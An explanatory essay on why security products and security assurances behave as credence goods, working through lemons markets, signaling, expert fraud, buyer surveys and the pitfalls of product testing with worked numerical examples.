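# Security as a credence good: the market for lemons in security products and in assurances of AI safety

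## Goods whose quality buyers cannot see

A credence good is a product or service whose quality the buyer cannot reliably judge even after using it. Economists usually give car repair and medical treatment as examples, but security also fits the definition. A company that installs a firewall hopes to have no breaches, but most of the time it would have none with a poor firewall either. A developer who calls an AI system safe asks customers and governments to accept a claim that is similarly hard to verify.

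The theory of such markets grew out of work on information asymmetry, where one side of a sale knows more than the other about the quality of the good. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that hidden quality can drive good products out of a market. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed when better sellers can make their quality known to buyers. Akerlof, Spence and Joseph Stiglitz shared the 2001 Nobel prize in economics for this work. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to the award, *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), restates the lemons argument using only arithmetic.

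### Why the good products leave

Suppose a market offers two kinds of product, secure and insecure. Each seller knows which kind it has, and buyers cannot tell.

| Product | Cost to supply | Worth to the buyer | Gain from a trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | $200,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| Insecure | $100,000 | $120,000 | $20,000 |

The two costs come from *Lemons and Liability*, a conference talk by Woods on software liability. The more expensive product has security reviews throughout development and a bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to report flaws. The cheaper product has neither. The values to the buyer are assumed for the example.

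If buyers could tell the products apart, secure ones would sell for between $200,000 and $300,000, insecure ones would sell for between $100,000 and $120,000, and every worthwhile trade would happen. Since they cannot, both kinds sell at one price. A buyer who thinks a share *s* of the products is secure will pay at most the average value, $120,000 + $180,000 × *s*. Sellers of secure products need at least $200,000, so they stay in the market only if *s* is at least 80/180, or about 44%.

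If 60% of products are secure, the average value is $228,000 and both kinds can sell. If only 40% are secure, the average falls to $192,000, and sellers of secure products would lose at least $8,000 on every sale. They withdraw, buyers realize that only insecure products remain, and the price cannot go above $120,000. The remaining products are lemons, American slang for defective cars. Economists call this process adverse selection. Because buyers cannot see quality, low-quality sellers are over-represented among those who still sell.

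With 40 secure and 60 insecure sellers, trade could create $5.2 million of value. Once the secure sellers have gone, it creates only $1.2 million, because each remaining sale creates $20,000 of value, compared with $100,000 for a secure sale. Akerlof argued that the cost of dishonesty in general includes the honest business it drives away, as well as what cheated buyers lose. Mistaken pessimism can do the same damage. If 60% of products are secure but buyers believe the figure is 30%, they offer at most $174,000, the secure sellers leave, and the buyers' later purchases, all of insecure products, seem to confirm their belief.

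With many grades of quality, the market can disappear. In the original paper's example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and one and a half times *x* to a buyer, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price *p*, only owners of cars worth less than *p* will sell. The average quality on offer is then *p*/2, which buyers value at three quarters of *p*. They refuse to pay *p*, the price drops, the best remaining cars leave, and the same thing happens at every lower price. This result depends on the numbers, and the cars would sell if buyers valued quality at more than twice what owners did. The two-quality version seems a better guide to security because it predicts a busy market in poor products, which fits the amount of security software on sale better than a prediction of no market.

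### When the maker chooses the quality

A used car's quality is already set when its owner sells it, but a software maker decides how much to spend on security. That choice introduces a separate problem, moral hazard, in which a party takes less care because the other side cannot observe its effort or because someone else bears the loss.

If all products sell at a single price *p*, a secure product earns its maker *p* minus $200,000 and an insecure one *p* minus $100,000. Whatever the price, a maker earns $100,000 more by skipping the security reviews. So even a market in which 90% of products are secure is not stable, although that share is far above the 44% threshold and buyers would pay up to $282,000.

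Akerlof argued that sellers have a weak incentive to improve quality because the reward goes mainly to sellers as a group. If one of 100 sellers spends $100,000 to switch from an insecure product to a secure one, the average value of a product rises by $1,800, and all 100 sellers can charge that much more. Together they gain $180,000, but the seller who paid for the improvement receives only $1,800 of it.

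Adverse selection and moral hazard are separate problems, and a cure for one may leave the other untouched. In health insurance, customers know more about their own health than the insurer does. As premiums rise, healthier people drop out and the insurer keeps the worst risks. Akerlof cited a 1956 survey in which 63% of Americans aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance but only 31% of those over 65 did. Compulsory cover solves adverse selection because nobody can drop out. It doesn't stop insured people from taking less care of themselves, and moral hazard in this strict sense affects public and private insurers equally. A security buyer faces both problems. Checking suppliers before signing may keep out those that are already careless, but it gives a careful supplier no reason to stay careful afterwards.

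### Search, experience and credence goods

How bad this gets depends on what buyers can find out, and when. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which buyers can judge by inspecting them before purchase, from experience goods, which they can judge only by using them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, which buyers cannot reliably judge even after use.

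Economists have since used the term "credence good" in two ways. Some mean goods where the customer can see the result but does not know what he needed. For example, a car owner can tell that his car runs again, but not whether it needed a new engine. Others mean goods where the customer knows what he wants but cannot see whether he got it, as with organic food or electricity from low-emission plants. Security has both problems, because a firm rarely knows how much protection it needs and cannot see how much it has bought.

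The buyer of a used car, by contrast, learns its quality after driving it for a while. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, distinguish the two markets slightly differently. In the lemons model the seller hides a characteristic of the good, while in a credence market the seller also has the expertise to say what the customer needs, and sells both the diagnosis and the cure. A security consultant who audits a network and then offers to fix the problems found is in this position.

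### Three ways for an expert to cheat

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) sorts the resulting frauds into three types. Undertreatment is providing a cheap service that does not solve the problem when the customer needs an expensive one. Overtreatment is providing an expensive service when a cheap one would have been enough. Overcharging is providing the cheap service and billing for the expensive one. Plausible counterparts in security are, in the same order, a filter that misses the attacks a bank faces, round-the-clock monitoring for a shop that needed only software updates, and an automated scan billed as a manual test.

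There is some evidence that such cheating is common in other trades. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which ordinary people were a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than doctors and their families. The US Department of Transportation estimated from a survey that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary.

In theory, markets can nevertheless produce honest experts. Suppose a small job costs a consultant $10,000 and a big job costs $50,000. At prices of $15,000 and $70,000, the big job brings four times the profit, so the consultant has an incentive to tell every client they need it. At $15,000 and $55,000, both jobs earn $5,000, and the consultant has no reason to lie. Clients who understand this will prefer consultants with equal markups, so competition pushes prices toward equal markups. Dulleck and Kerschbamer proved that experts will be honest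 if customers are all alike, if a customer who gets a diagnosis stays with the same expert for the treatment, and if either the customer can verify which service the expert performed or the law holds the expert liable for inadequate treatment.

These conditions are hard to meet. Chiu and Karni modeled customers who differ in their patience and in the cost of getting a second opinion. They found no equilibrium free of fraud, even though suppliers in their model must always fix the problem. Security buyers differ at least as much as car owners do.

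In a laboratory market with 936 participants, Dulleck and colleagues switched liability, verifiability, reputation and competition on and off in all sixteen combinations. Liability made a large difference and verifiability very little, although theory predicts that they should work equally well. Letting customers recognize sellers from earlier rounds hardly helped. Competition lowered prices and brought in the most trade, but without liability sellers often still delivered too little. Participants playing sellers in a laboratory differ from security vendors, so the ranking matters more here than the size of any effect.

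The liability result is difficult to apply to security, though. In the car repair model, the customer is satisfied in three cases out of four. In the fourth, undertreatment, the car still will not start, and liability works because the customer notices. An undertreated security customer notices only if an attack succeeds.

### How many quiet years count as proof

Buyers learn little about a security product's quality from using it. Suppose attackers breach a good product in 2% of years and a bad one in 10%, with each year independent of the others. The probability of a year without a breach is then 0.98 with the good product and 0.90 with the bad one, so each such year favors the good product by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09 to 1. These ratios multiply over successive breach-free years.

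| Years without a breach | Chance with the good product | Chance with the bad product | Evidence for the good product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 90% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 5 | 90% | 59% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 10 | 82% | 35% | 2.3 to 1 |
| 20 | 67% | 12% | 5.5 to 1 |
| 35 | 49% | 2.5% | 20 to 1 |

It takes about 35 years without a breach to give buyers 20 to 1 evidence that a product is good, a reasonable standard for a serious purchase. About half of all good products will suffer at least one breach in that time, so the maker of a good product cannot count on ever having such a record. A breach is five times as likely with a bad product as with a good one, so a single breach cancels the evidence from about 19 years without one. But buyers get this evidence only after the harm is done, and it can mislead them, because one good product in fifty will be breached in its first year.

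Pooling the experience of many customers would shorten the wait. Thirty-five customers who each go a year without a breach provide as much evidence as one customer who goes 35 years without one, as long as they all report breaches honestly and no single attack hits many of them at once.

The calculation also does not account for attackers choosing their targets and learning. If they neglect a bad product, perhaps because few valuable firms use it, and breach it in only 4% of years, the breach-free record needed for 20-to-1 evidence grows from 35 years to about 145. Once attackers take an interest in the product, that record is no longer evidence of quality. Products also change. Bruce Schneier complained in *A Security Market for Lemons*, on Schneier on Security, that by the time anyone has tested a product, its vendor has released a new version.

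### Security products and the security of other products

People buy security in two ways. They buy security products, such as antivirus software, firewalls and encrypted drives, for protection. They also buy ordinary products, such as accounting programs and office routers, that are more or less secure. Buyers can judge most of what an ordinary product does, such as whether an accounting program produces correct invoices, so it is mostly a search or experience good, but its security is a credence good.

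The difference affects how quality gets lost. A maker of accounting software that moves $100,000 from security reviews to new features trades unseen security for visible features, and may well win sales. A maker of antivirus software has fewer visible features to distract buyers from weak protection, but its customers are paying for the protection itself, which nobody can check. Woods applies the lemons argument to both, taking costs from ordinary software development and later examples from products that protect laptops and servers. The running example can stand for either, but the $300,000 is the value of protection alone for antivirus software and of a whole working program for accounting software.

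### What a signal has to cost

A seller with a good product would like to prove it, but any seller can claim to have one. Spence argued that an observable action can show buyers which sellers have good products only if it costs low-quality sellers more than high-quality ones. If it costs both the same, both will find it worth doing or neither will, and buyers will learn nothing.

In the original example, some workers produce 1 unit and others 2, and an employer cannot tell them apart. A level *y* of schooling costs the first group *y* and the second only *y*/2, and by assumption it teaches nothing useful. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of schooling and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers do not enroll if 2 − *y\** is less than 1, and the more productive ones do if 2 − *y\**/2 is more than 1. Any *y\** between 1 and 2 satisfies both conditions. This is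 a separating outcome, in which good and bad sellers behave differently and buyers can tell them apart. In a pooling outcome they look the same, as when the employer ignores schooling and pays everyone the average, so nobody has a reason to enroll.

In the running example, suppose buyers pay the full $300,000 for a product with some signal of security and $120,000 for one without it. A secure seller cannot sell at the lower price and makes $100,000 at the higher one before paying for the signal, so it will spend up to that much on it. An insecure seller makes $20,000 without the signal and $200,000 with it, so it will spend up to $180,000. The signal separates the two only if it costs the secure seller less than $100,000 and the insecure seller more than $180,000. A flat fee cannot do this, because the insecure seller will pay any fee that the secure seller will.

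Makers who can choose their quality need stronger incentives to build secure products. A secure product must earn them more than the $20,000 they could make by selling an insecure one honestly, so its signal can cost at most $80,000. Faking the signal must also cost at least $100,000 more than earning it. Otherwise, the money saved by skipping security work would cover the extra cost of faking it.

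A signal can work and still be wasteful. In Spence's education example, the less productive workers always lose from signaling, because without schooling everyone would earn the average. If the more productive workers are in the majority, they lose too, because even the least schooling that sets them apart costs them more than it adds to their wages. Spence also warned that a signal identifies only the ability that makes it easy to send. An action that is easy for well-organized companies identifies well-organized companies, not necessarily those with secure products. *Security Signaling*, on Shostack + Friends Blog, summarizes what security buyers need as a signal that is easy to read and hard to fake.

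### The remedies Akerlof listed

Akerlof's lemons paper ends by naming guarantees, brand names, chains and licensing as institutions that counteract uncertainty about quality. Guarantees move the risk from buyer to seller. Brand names let a disappointed customer retaliate by not buying again. Chains do the same for travelers, which is why American chain restaurants cluster along highways, where few customers know the local cooking. Licensing covers doctors, lawyers and barbers, and diplomas serve a similar purpose. Akerlof also warns that such institutions tend to concentrate power, which has its own ill effects.

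Akerlof had experience goods in mind, and some of his remedies work less well for security. Brands and chains depend on customers who notice bad quality and go elsewhere, but at the breach rates above, nine out of ten customers of the bad product have no breach in a given year. A guarantee, such as a security vendor's warranty, requires a failure that the customer can detect and prove. With licensing, someone else judges the product, but the buyer has to trust the licensor. All four remedies also assume that somebody, whether the seller or the licensor, can tell a secure product from an insecure one.

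## Working out who lacks the information in a security sale

Writers on the economics of security disagree about who, if anyone, knows how secure a product is. Some say the seller knows and the buyer does not, as in Akerlof's used car market. Others worry more about experts who tell clients what protection they need and then sell it to them. Ian Grigg, who writes on security and finance, argued that neither the buyer nor the seller knows. The remedy depends on who is right. For instance, asking good sellers to prove their quality won't work if they can't tell whether their own products are good.

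### The seller knows and the buyer does not

Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology does. Among several incentive problems, he included buyers' inability to judge quality, which he used to explain why poor security products drive out good ones even where sellers compete. *Information Security Economics* (2007), by Anderson and Moore, illustrates this with prices. A buyer who cannot tell whether a $20 antivirus program is better than a $10 one may as well buy the cheaper one, so makers compete on price and quality falls.

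The best-known case is a USB drive called Secustick. Its maker said that the drive erased itself after too many wrong passwords, that French intelligence had commissioned and approved it, and that many militaries and banks used it. The technology site Tweakers.net examined one and found that it had no self-destruct feature, that anyone could get around the password, and that it did not encrypt the data. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier described the case on his blog, Schneier on Security, and said he could not tell whether an encrypted drive he had just received from Kingston Technology was any better. Makers of such drives named the same encryption algorithms and made the same promises.

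Schneier also explained why the less secure drive tends to win. Good security takes time to design and more time to test, and it usually means leaving features out, so the insecure drive reaches the shops sooner, costs less and does more. He saw the same pattern in firewalls, the programs that filter traffic into a network. More than a hundred competed in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and the few that survived were easy to set up and did not annoy their users. Buyers could not tell which firewalls were more secure, so they chose by the qualities they could see. This is an expert's recollection, and nobody went back to check whether the firewalls that failed had been more secure.

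If sellers know more than buyers about a product's security, the remedy is to get that knowledge to the buyer through a signal, compulsory disclosure or an examiner the buyer trusts. But the buyer is often an organization, and Anderson pointed out that the knowledge can reach one part of it and go no further. Managers often buy products they know to be mediocre because nobody gets fired for choosing a famous supplier. A better test report would not help a company whose purchasing manager already knows the product is mediocre and buys it anyway.

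### The seller decides what the buyer needs

Many companies buy security advice and protection from the same firm. Ke, Hui and Yue, in *Information Security as a Credence Good* (2013), modeled this seller as a managed security service provider, a company that other companies pay to run their security. In their model, only the provider can diagnose a client's risk exactly, and they studied whether it would tell the client what it found.

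Suppose every client has a system worth $1 million. Half of the clients face a 60% chance of an attack, and the other half face a 20% chance. Protection of quality *q* stops a share *q* of attacks and costs ½*cq*², where *c* is $1 million for a client doing the work itself and $800,000 for the more efficient provider.

A client that does not know its risk has to plan for the average, 40%. Its expected cost in millions of dollars is 0.4(1 − *q*) + ½*q*², which is lowest when *q* is 0.4. At that level, it expects to lose $240,000 to attacks and spends $80,000 on protection, so it will pay a provider up to $320,000 to take over the whole risk.

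The provider has to take on the whole risk because clients in the model cannot see how hard it works. If it owed them nothing after an attack, it would keep the fee and do nothing. If it promises to repay all losses, it protects clients properly, stopping 75% of attacks on high-risk clients and 25% of attacks on the others. This liability prevents undertreatment, but the problem of diagnosis remains.

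| Client | Cost of protecting itself if it knows its risk | Provider's cost of serving it | Provider's profit at honest prices | Provider's profit at a single price of $320,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | $420,000 | $375,000 | $45,000 | −$55,000 |
| Low risk | $180,000 | $175,000 | $5,000 | $145,000 |
| Average | $300,000 | $275,000 | $25,000 | $45,000 |

The provider loses $20,000 per client if it honestly reveals each client's risk. A client that knows its risk can protect itself more sensibly without the provider, which limits what the provider can charge. The provider therefore does best by charging everyone the same and revealing nothing. Low-risk clients then subsidize high-risk ones without knowing it. They may also learn to ignore the provider's warnings, because the provider wants every client to feel endangered.

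If clients can buy a second diagnosis from a consultant, on these figures it is worth up to $20,000 to each client, the difference between $320,000 and the $300,000 the client would pay on average if it knew its risk. The provider can now quote $420,000 to high-risk clients and $180,000 to low-risk ones. Clients accept a low quote at once but check a high one, and they leave if they catch an overcharge. Ke and colleagues concluded that a cheap second diagnosis makes the provider honest.

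Clients must check about 98% of high quotes to make cheating unprofitable, though, because a provider earns $245,000 from an undetected overcharge on a low-risk client, compared with $5,000 from charging that client honestly. Some cheating should still survive, although much less than before, because clients have no reason to pay for checks if the provider never cheats. A $10,000 check that exposes a $240,000 overcharge is worthwhile only if at least one high quote in 24 is false.

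Even this no longer holds when the clients' systems are connected. In the extended model, when attackers break into one client, every other client on the provider's network loses a share ε of its system's value. With *m* clients, a break-in does roughly 1 + ε(*m* − 1) times the damage it would do if the systems were separate. With 100 clients and an ε of 1%, that is 1.99 times the damage. Each new client endangers the others, so the provider limits how many it serves, and places become scarce.

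A provider with limited places prefers high-risk clients, which in the table bring in nine times the profit of low-risk ones at honest prices, so it no longer minds losing a low-risk client that discovers an overcharge. If there are enough high-risk clients to fill its places, it quotes everyone the high price. The clients pay for second opinions, after which the high-risk ones stay and the low-risk ones leave and make do with their own, more expensive protection. Second opinions still protect clients from overpaying, but the provider's diagnosis is worthless again.

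The model is short and purely theoretical, and real providers sometimes misdiagnose and face more than two kinds of client. Its practical advice is still reasonable. Clients should get the diagnosis from someone who does not sell the treatment, but they should not expect this to discipline a provider that has more willing customers than it can safely connect.

### Neither side knows

Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, accepted that buyers of security lack information but denied that sellers therefore have it. He began with how a buyer would value a product. If an incident costs *C* and has probability *p*, the expected loss is *Cp*. A product that cuts the cost of an incident by a share *S* and its probability by a share *s* is worth *Cp* × (*S* + *s* − *Ss*). For example, if a breach would cost $1 million and has a 5% chance of happening each year, a product that halves both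 figures is worth $37,500 a year. Companies routinely do harder calculations than this, but Grigg argued that in security nobody, including the seller, can supply *S* and *s*.

His example is a burglar alarm. An owner can test a gate by kicking it, but checking that an alarm beeps when it should does not show that it reduces burglary. Hiring a burglar to test the alarm would not settle the matter either, because one burglar is not representative of the others and might not report honestly. Burglars also adapt. Unlike a storm, an attacker looks for the gap that the standard tests missed. The seller has no more access to the attacker's plans than the buyer has.

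Grigg sorted markets by who has the information:

| | Buyer knows | Buyer does not know |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller knows** | Efficient goods | Lemons, such as used cars |
| **Seller does not know** | "Limes", such as insurance | Silver bullets, such as security |

Grigg uses "limes" for markets like health insurance, where the customer knows more than the company. In software engineers' slang, a silver bullet is a product that people claim is effective without any rational basis. An early version of the table appears in Financial Cryptography's *We pluck the lemons; you get the plums* (2007), which Grigg posted in reply to Schneier's essay the day it came out.

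Grigg admitted that his evidence was anecdotal, mostly grand marketing, contracts that disclaim fitness for any purpose, and security specialists confessing that they do not know how much security is enough. A calculation in Anderson's 2001 paper supports him better. Suppose a large program has a million bugs, and a tester needs a billion hours on average to find any particular one. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one bug. A defender who tests for 10 million hours will find about 10,000. That is 1% of the total, so there is a 99% chance that the attacker's bug is not among them. (Anderson gave 100,000 bugs and 10%, which does not follow from his figures, but the conclusion is the same.) A vendor can therefore test for 10,000 times as long as an attacker and still not know whether its product is secure. Anderson and Moore later conceded that security is in some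 cases worse than a lemons market, because even the vendor does not know how secure its software is.

Still, Secustick's maker was in a good position to know that its drive did not encrypt anything. Both views seem right about different things. A seller usually knows whether it encrypted the data, reviewed the code or hired testers. It does not know which flaws remain or which attackers will look for them. In the running example, the makers know whether they spent the extra $100,000 on security reviews and a bug bounty, which a buyer would pay to learn, but none of them knows whether the product will be breached next year.

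### Why ignorant buyers copy each other

Grigg argued that if nobody can tell which security products work, buyers choose whatever will be easiest to defend after a breach. A breach brings bad publicity as well as direct losses, and competitors are eager to say that they would have been more careful. This criticism is harder to make against a company that used the same products as everyone else.

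Suppose a breach costs a company $1 million directly, plus $3 million in blame if the company had departed from common practice. With the standard product, the chance of a breach is 5% a year, so the expected cost is $50,000. A better but unusual product cuts the chance to 3%, but the expected cost rises to 3% of $4 million, or $120,000. Switching would save the company money only if the new product cut the chance of a breach below 1.25%. If every company reasons this way, they all stay with the standard set of measures, called best practices, because none gains by switching alone. This holds even if the set took shape largely by accident.

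Attackers can also study whatever standard is set. In late 2004, American banking regulators began to insist on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Grigg noted that within a year, before the banks had agreed on how to comply, attackers had a way around it using malicious software inside the customer's browser that waits for the customer to log in.

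Signals, a usual remedy in the lemons literature, can't help much in this kind of market because there is little private knowledge to signal. Grigg wanted to create more knowledge. He praised a California law that required companies to notify people whose personal data they had lost. After ChoicePoint, a data broker, disclosed a large breach in February 2005, a wave of similar admissions followed within a month. He took this as a sign that breaches had always been common and only the disclosure was new. He also wanted regulators to stop certifying best practices and reward experiments instead. That advice looks riskier. Companies that investigate their products carefully might do better without a common standard, but many companies don't investigate, and for them the standard may be the only security they have.

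### How buyers say they choose

Joseph Hubback, an independent consultant, interviewed more than 100 people in the security trade for Debate Security's *Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy* (2020). About half were chief information security officers (CISOs), the executives who run security in large organizations. When asked open questions, 90% described a problem with how well security technology works. Hubback suggested an economic cause only after they had answered, and everyone who had seen a problem agreed.

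The 90% is stronger evidence than the agreement, because people who have just complained about a product have little reason to reject an explanation that blames the market. The funding also matters, because Garrison Technology, a security vendor, paid for Hubback's time, though he kept editorial control. The report recommends that private companies move toward the stricter testing that secretive government agencies use, and it lists Garrison among the vendors that already sell to such customers.

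The interviewees had no common definition of what it means for a security product to work, and most needed a couple of minutes to think about the question. One vendor did not know which certificates its own products held. These answers fit Grigg's diagnosis at least as well as Akerlof's, although Debate Security describes the market as one for lemons.

One expert in the study guessed that 80% of organizations do not really investigate whether a tool does its job, 19% look into it, and 1% run a full set of tests. Other interviewees broadly supported the guess. More than half of the CISOs mentioned peer advice as a key part of their decisions. If the guess is right, a CISO who asks five peers at random has about a 5% chance of reaching at least one who ran the full tests. The other peers may be passing on advice they got from someone else.

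For *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment* (2015), Moore, Dynes and Chang interviewed 40 security executives, most of them identified by IBM, which sponsored the study. The executives ranked industry best practices and formal frameworks highest among their ways of setting priorities, and very few had used a numerical return on investment. They ranked what peers were doing last. This seems to contradict Hubback's interviews, but best practices are largely a record of what peers do, and executives may prefer the more respectable name. About 46% thought their own organization spent about the right amount on security, while only 7% thought so of their peers. Those opinions are hard to reconcile unless the sample had unusually good judgment, and they suggest that executives have no agreed way to judge how much spending is enough.

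For *Perfect is the Enemy of Good* (2025), Ruth, Rivera and colleagues interviewed 16 current and former American CISOs in 2023. The sample is small and was partly recruited through personal contacts, but the interviews are recent and no vendor's sales depended on the answers. The CISOs lacked meaningful measures of what security controls were worth to the business, and relied instead on persuasion and compromise. Most treated compliance with official standards as a minimum, and one remarked that a company could be compliant and "completely hackable".

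Larger surveys exist, but less is known about their methods. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) quotes research that Microsoft and the security company RSA commissioned from the analyst firm Forrester. Nearly all the companies in that research rated their controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. More recently, the trade site CIO Influence reported a survey in which 35% of security teams used AI tools to help select products and 56% said industry analysts had lost importance. Buyers most often asked for website content and solution briefs, which are usually the vendor's own account of its product.

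All of this evidence concerns buyers. It supports the view that they cannot measure what they are buying, but it does not show how much the sellers know. Grigg made the same point about the Forrester findings.

### Growing sales and identical copies

In Akerlof's argument, trade shrinks when buyers cannot see quality. Yet Debate Security cites surveys showing that spending on cybersecurity rose 58% in about five years, to £121 billion, while breaches rose 67%. This growth does not necessarily contradict the theory, because a market that has lost its good products can still grow if the threat grows, and buyers whose products fail may buy more. Hubback wrote that such failures push organizations to layer many different products.

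The growth in spending does count against one version of the theory. Suppose that in the running example, where 40% of products were secure before the secure sellers left, attacks get worse and both products become worth 50% more to buyers, $450,000 and $180,000. The average value across all sellers is now $288,000, well above the $200,000 it costs to supply a secure product. Unless buyers remain too pessimistic to offer that much, the secure sellers can return, and complaints about quality should fade as spending rises. If makers choose their quality, however, it does not recover, because skipping security work still saves them $100,000. High spending with persistent complaints therefore fits moral hazard better than adverse selection, at least if the cost of building a secure product has not risen as fast as the threat.

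The cryptographer Hal Finney (2007) raised a sharper objection in *interesting paper on the economics of security*, a post to a cryptography mailing list. He argued that security products are not much like used cars. Every used car has its own history, so a buyer learns little about one from knowing about another, but copies of a program are identical, so one examination could in principle inform every buyer. He pointed to a recent public comparison of ten antivirus programs, whose results differed widely.

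Jerry Leichter (2007), replying in the same thread, observed that used-car buyers can also pay for information, by hiring an independent mechanic, but too few do. He thought antivirus buyers were similar. Most used what came with the computer, what a friend recommended or a name they recognized, and few could have understood a review. He also thought that Finney had picked the easy case, since testers can at least run an antivirus program against known viruses. Encryption is far harder to test, and intrusion detection systems, which watch a network for signs of attack, were black boxes that people bought on reputation. Leichter also cited antivirus software for Apple's Mac. By his account no Mac viruses were circulating at the time, but vendors sold scanners anyway and advertised the size of their databases. Florian Weimer (2007) added that the published tests he had seen were mostly worthless,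 because they did not weight their results by the threats that users actually face.

Finney's point is partly right. Because copies of a product are identical, buyers could share one examination at little cost each, but no buyer is obliged to pay for it. One telecommunications CISO told Hubback that each detailed set of tests cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A $300,000 test shared among 1,000 buyers costs $300 each, but any single buyer would do better to wait for the other 999 to pay and then read the result. An insurer, a government or a buyers' club could solve this problem, which is more tractable than the one in a used-car market, where every car is different.

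John Neystadt, a reader of Schneier's essay, objected that security software differs from used cars in another way: someone selling a used car does not care about his reputation, while a software company hopes to sell the next version to the same customer. This would be a strong objection if customers learned how well a product works by using it, but Woods is ambiguous about whether they do. He calls security products credence goods but defines the term as goods whose effectiveness buyers cannot observe until after purchase, which is the definition of an experience good. Later he says that effectiveness is hard to judge even after installing the product. If that is right, customers may renew a poor product for years, and the hope of repeat business gives its maker little reason to improve it.

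### What informed buyers would still not buy

Even if every buyer knew exactly how secure every product was, security would still be imperfect. Some of the shortfall would not be a failure, because a company that weighs its own losses and accepts a risk is making an ordinary decision. Ruth and colleagues found that the CISOs they studied did not want flawless security, because it would burden the rest of the business too much. Weaknesses persisted mainly because fixing them made no business sense, even where the fix was technically easy.

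The problem is different when somebody else bears the loss. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the sale. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that a computer user might happily spend $100 on protection from attack but not even $1 to stop attackers from using the machine against Amazon or Microsoft. Suppose a secure home router costs $20 more to make, saves its owner $5 in expected losses and saves strangers $40. A perfectly informed owner will refuse to pay the extra $20, although it would prevent $45 of harm. If the router instead saved the owner $40 and strangers $5, an honest label would be enough to persuade the owner to pay.

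Cash machine fraud shows how much it can matter who bears the losses. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Anderson found that banks in those three countries grew careless. They spent more on security than American banks did and suffered more fraud. Banks controlled the machines in every country, but they differed in whether they paid when the machines failed.

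Externalities can also discourage buyers from protecting themselves. Anderson and Moore describe work by Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal on risks that neighbors share. An apartment owner who installs sprinklers makes the apartments next door safer, which gives their owners less reason to install sprinklers too. Some internet protections are also of little use until many others adopt them, so everyone waits. SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers securely, avoided this problem because a company that adopted it alone benefited immediately.

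The race to market is a separate reason for weak security. Software costs a great deal to write and almost nothing to copy, customers find it hard to switch, and a program becomes more valuable as more people use it. Markets like this tend to end up with one dominant firm, so releasing a product early matters more than making it secure. Anderson described the resulting policy as shipping on Tuesday and getting it right by version 3, and he considered it perfectly rational. A company building a platform also has to attract other developers, and strict security makes their work harder, so it starts with little protection. Once it dominates the market, it may add more in a form that locks customers in.

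Buyers who know that a platform is insecure may still choose it. If the secure platform is worth $20 more to a customer for its security but $50 less because few programs run on it, the customer will choose the insecure one. A security label would not change that choice, because the customer already knows which platform is more secure. A rule requiring every competitor to do the same security work before launch could change the outcome, because a firm that did the work would no longer fall behind its rivals.

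## Testing a security product before and after buying it

The most direct remedy for hidden quality is to inspect the product. About two-thirds of the participants in Debate Security's study proposed independent, open testing as the way to restore buyers' trust. But as Leichter objected, some products are much harder to test than antivirus software, and even the easier tests can go wrong in several ways.

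### The steps of a useful test

A tester first has to state which attackers the product should stop, because a good result against one group may mean little against another. Advertisements tend to leave out which attackers a test covered. CrowdStrike, a large American security company, advertised a score of 100% in a 2025 test by the British laboratory SE Labs, in which the testers used well-established techniques and publicly available tools. That score is useful to a small firm that expects such attacks, but much less useful to a defense ministry whose enemies write their own tools.

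The tester needs attacks that the vendor has not seen. Suppose product A stops 90% of all attacks and product B only 60%, but B's maker knows 80 of the 100 attacks in the test and has written a rule to block each one. B stops those 80 and 12 of the other 20, so it scores 92 to A's 90.

The tester also has to count false alarms as well as missed attacks, because a product that flags every event will miss no attacks. Suppose a company's computers record a million events a day, ten of which belong to an attack. A product that flags all ten and just 0.1% of the harmless events raises about 1,000 false alarms. Checking them at five minutes each takes about 83 hours of work a day. Laboratories therefore include harmless activity in their tests. For SE Labs' *Advanced Security Test Report* (2026), testers ran legitimate files alongside ransomware and found that CrowdStrike's Falcon raised no false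 alarms.

The number of attacks in a test matters too. A product that misses 3% of attacks has about a 5% chance of stopping 100 out of 100, so a perfect score does not rule out a 3% miss rate.

Security products need repeated testing because vendors update them and attackers change their methods. After the purchase, buyers can do some of this testing by running harmless imitations of attacks on their own network whenever the product has a major update. This also checks whether they have set the product up properly, which no laboratory can do for them.

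### Who pays the laboratory

Comparative tests cover antivirus software and the endpoint products that succeeded it, which watch laptops and servers for signs of an attack. Vendors often pay for these tests and may also control which results buyers see. For AV-Comparatives' *Shellcode Execution / Process Injection Certification Test 2026* (2026), vendors applied to take part, and the laboratory published reports only on products that passed.

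If a weak product has a 30% chance of passing any one test, and its maker enters it in six tests whose failures go unpublished, the maker has an 88% chance of getting at least one pass to advertise. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor for the results of every test the product entered in the past year, including those it failed.

Laboratories can also earn money from readers. According to SecurityWeek, NSS Labs, an American testing company, charged vendors nothing for its group tests. It earned its income from selling reports and from other tests that vendors paid for, so it depended on vendors for only part of its income.

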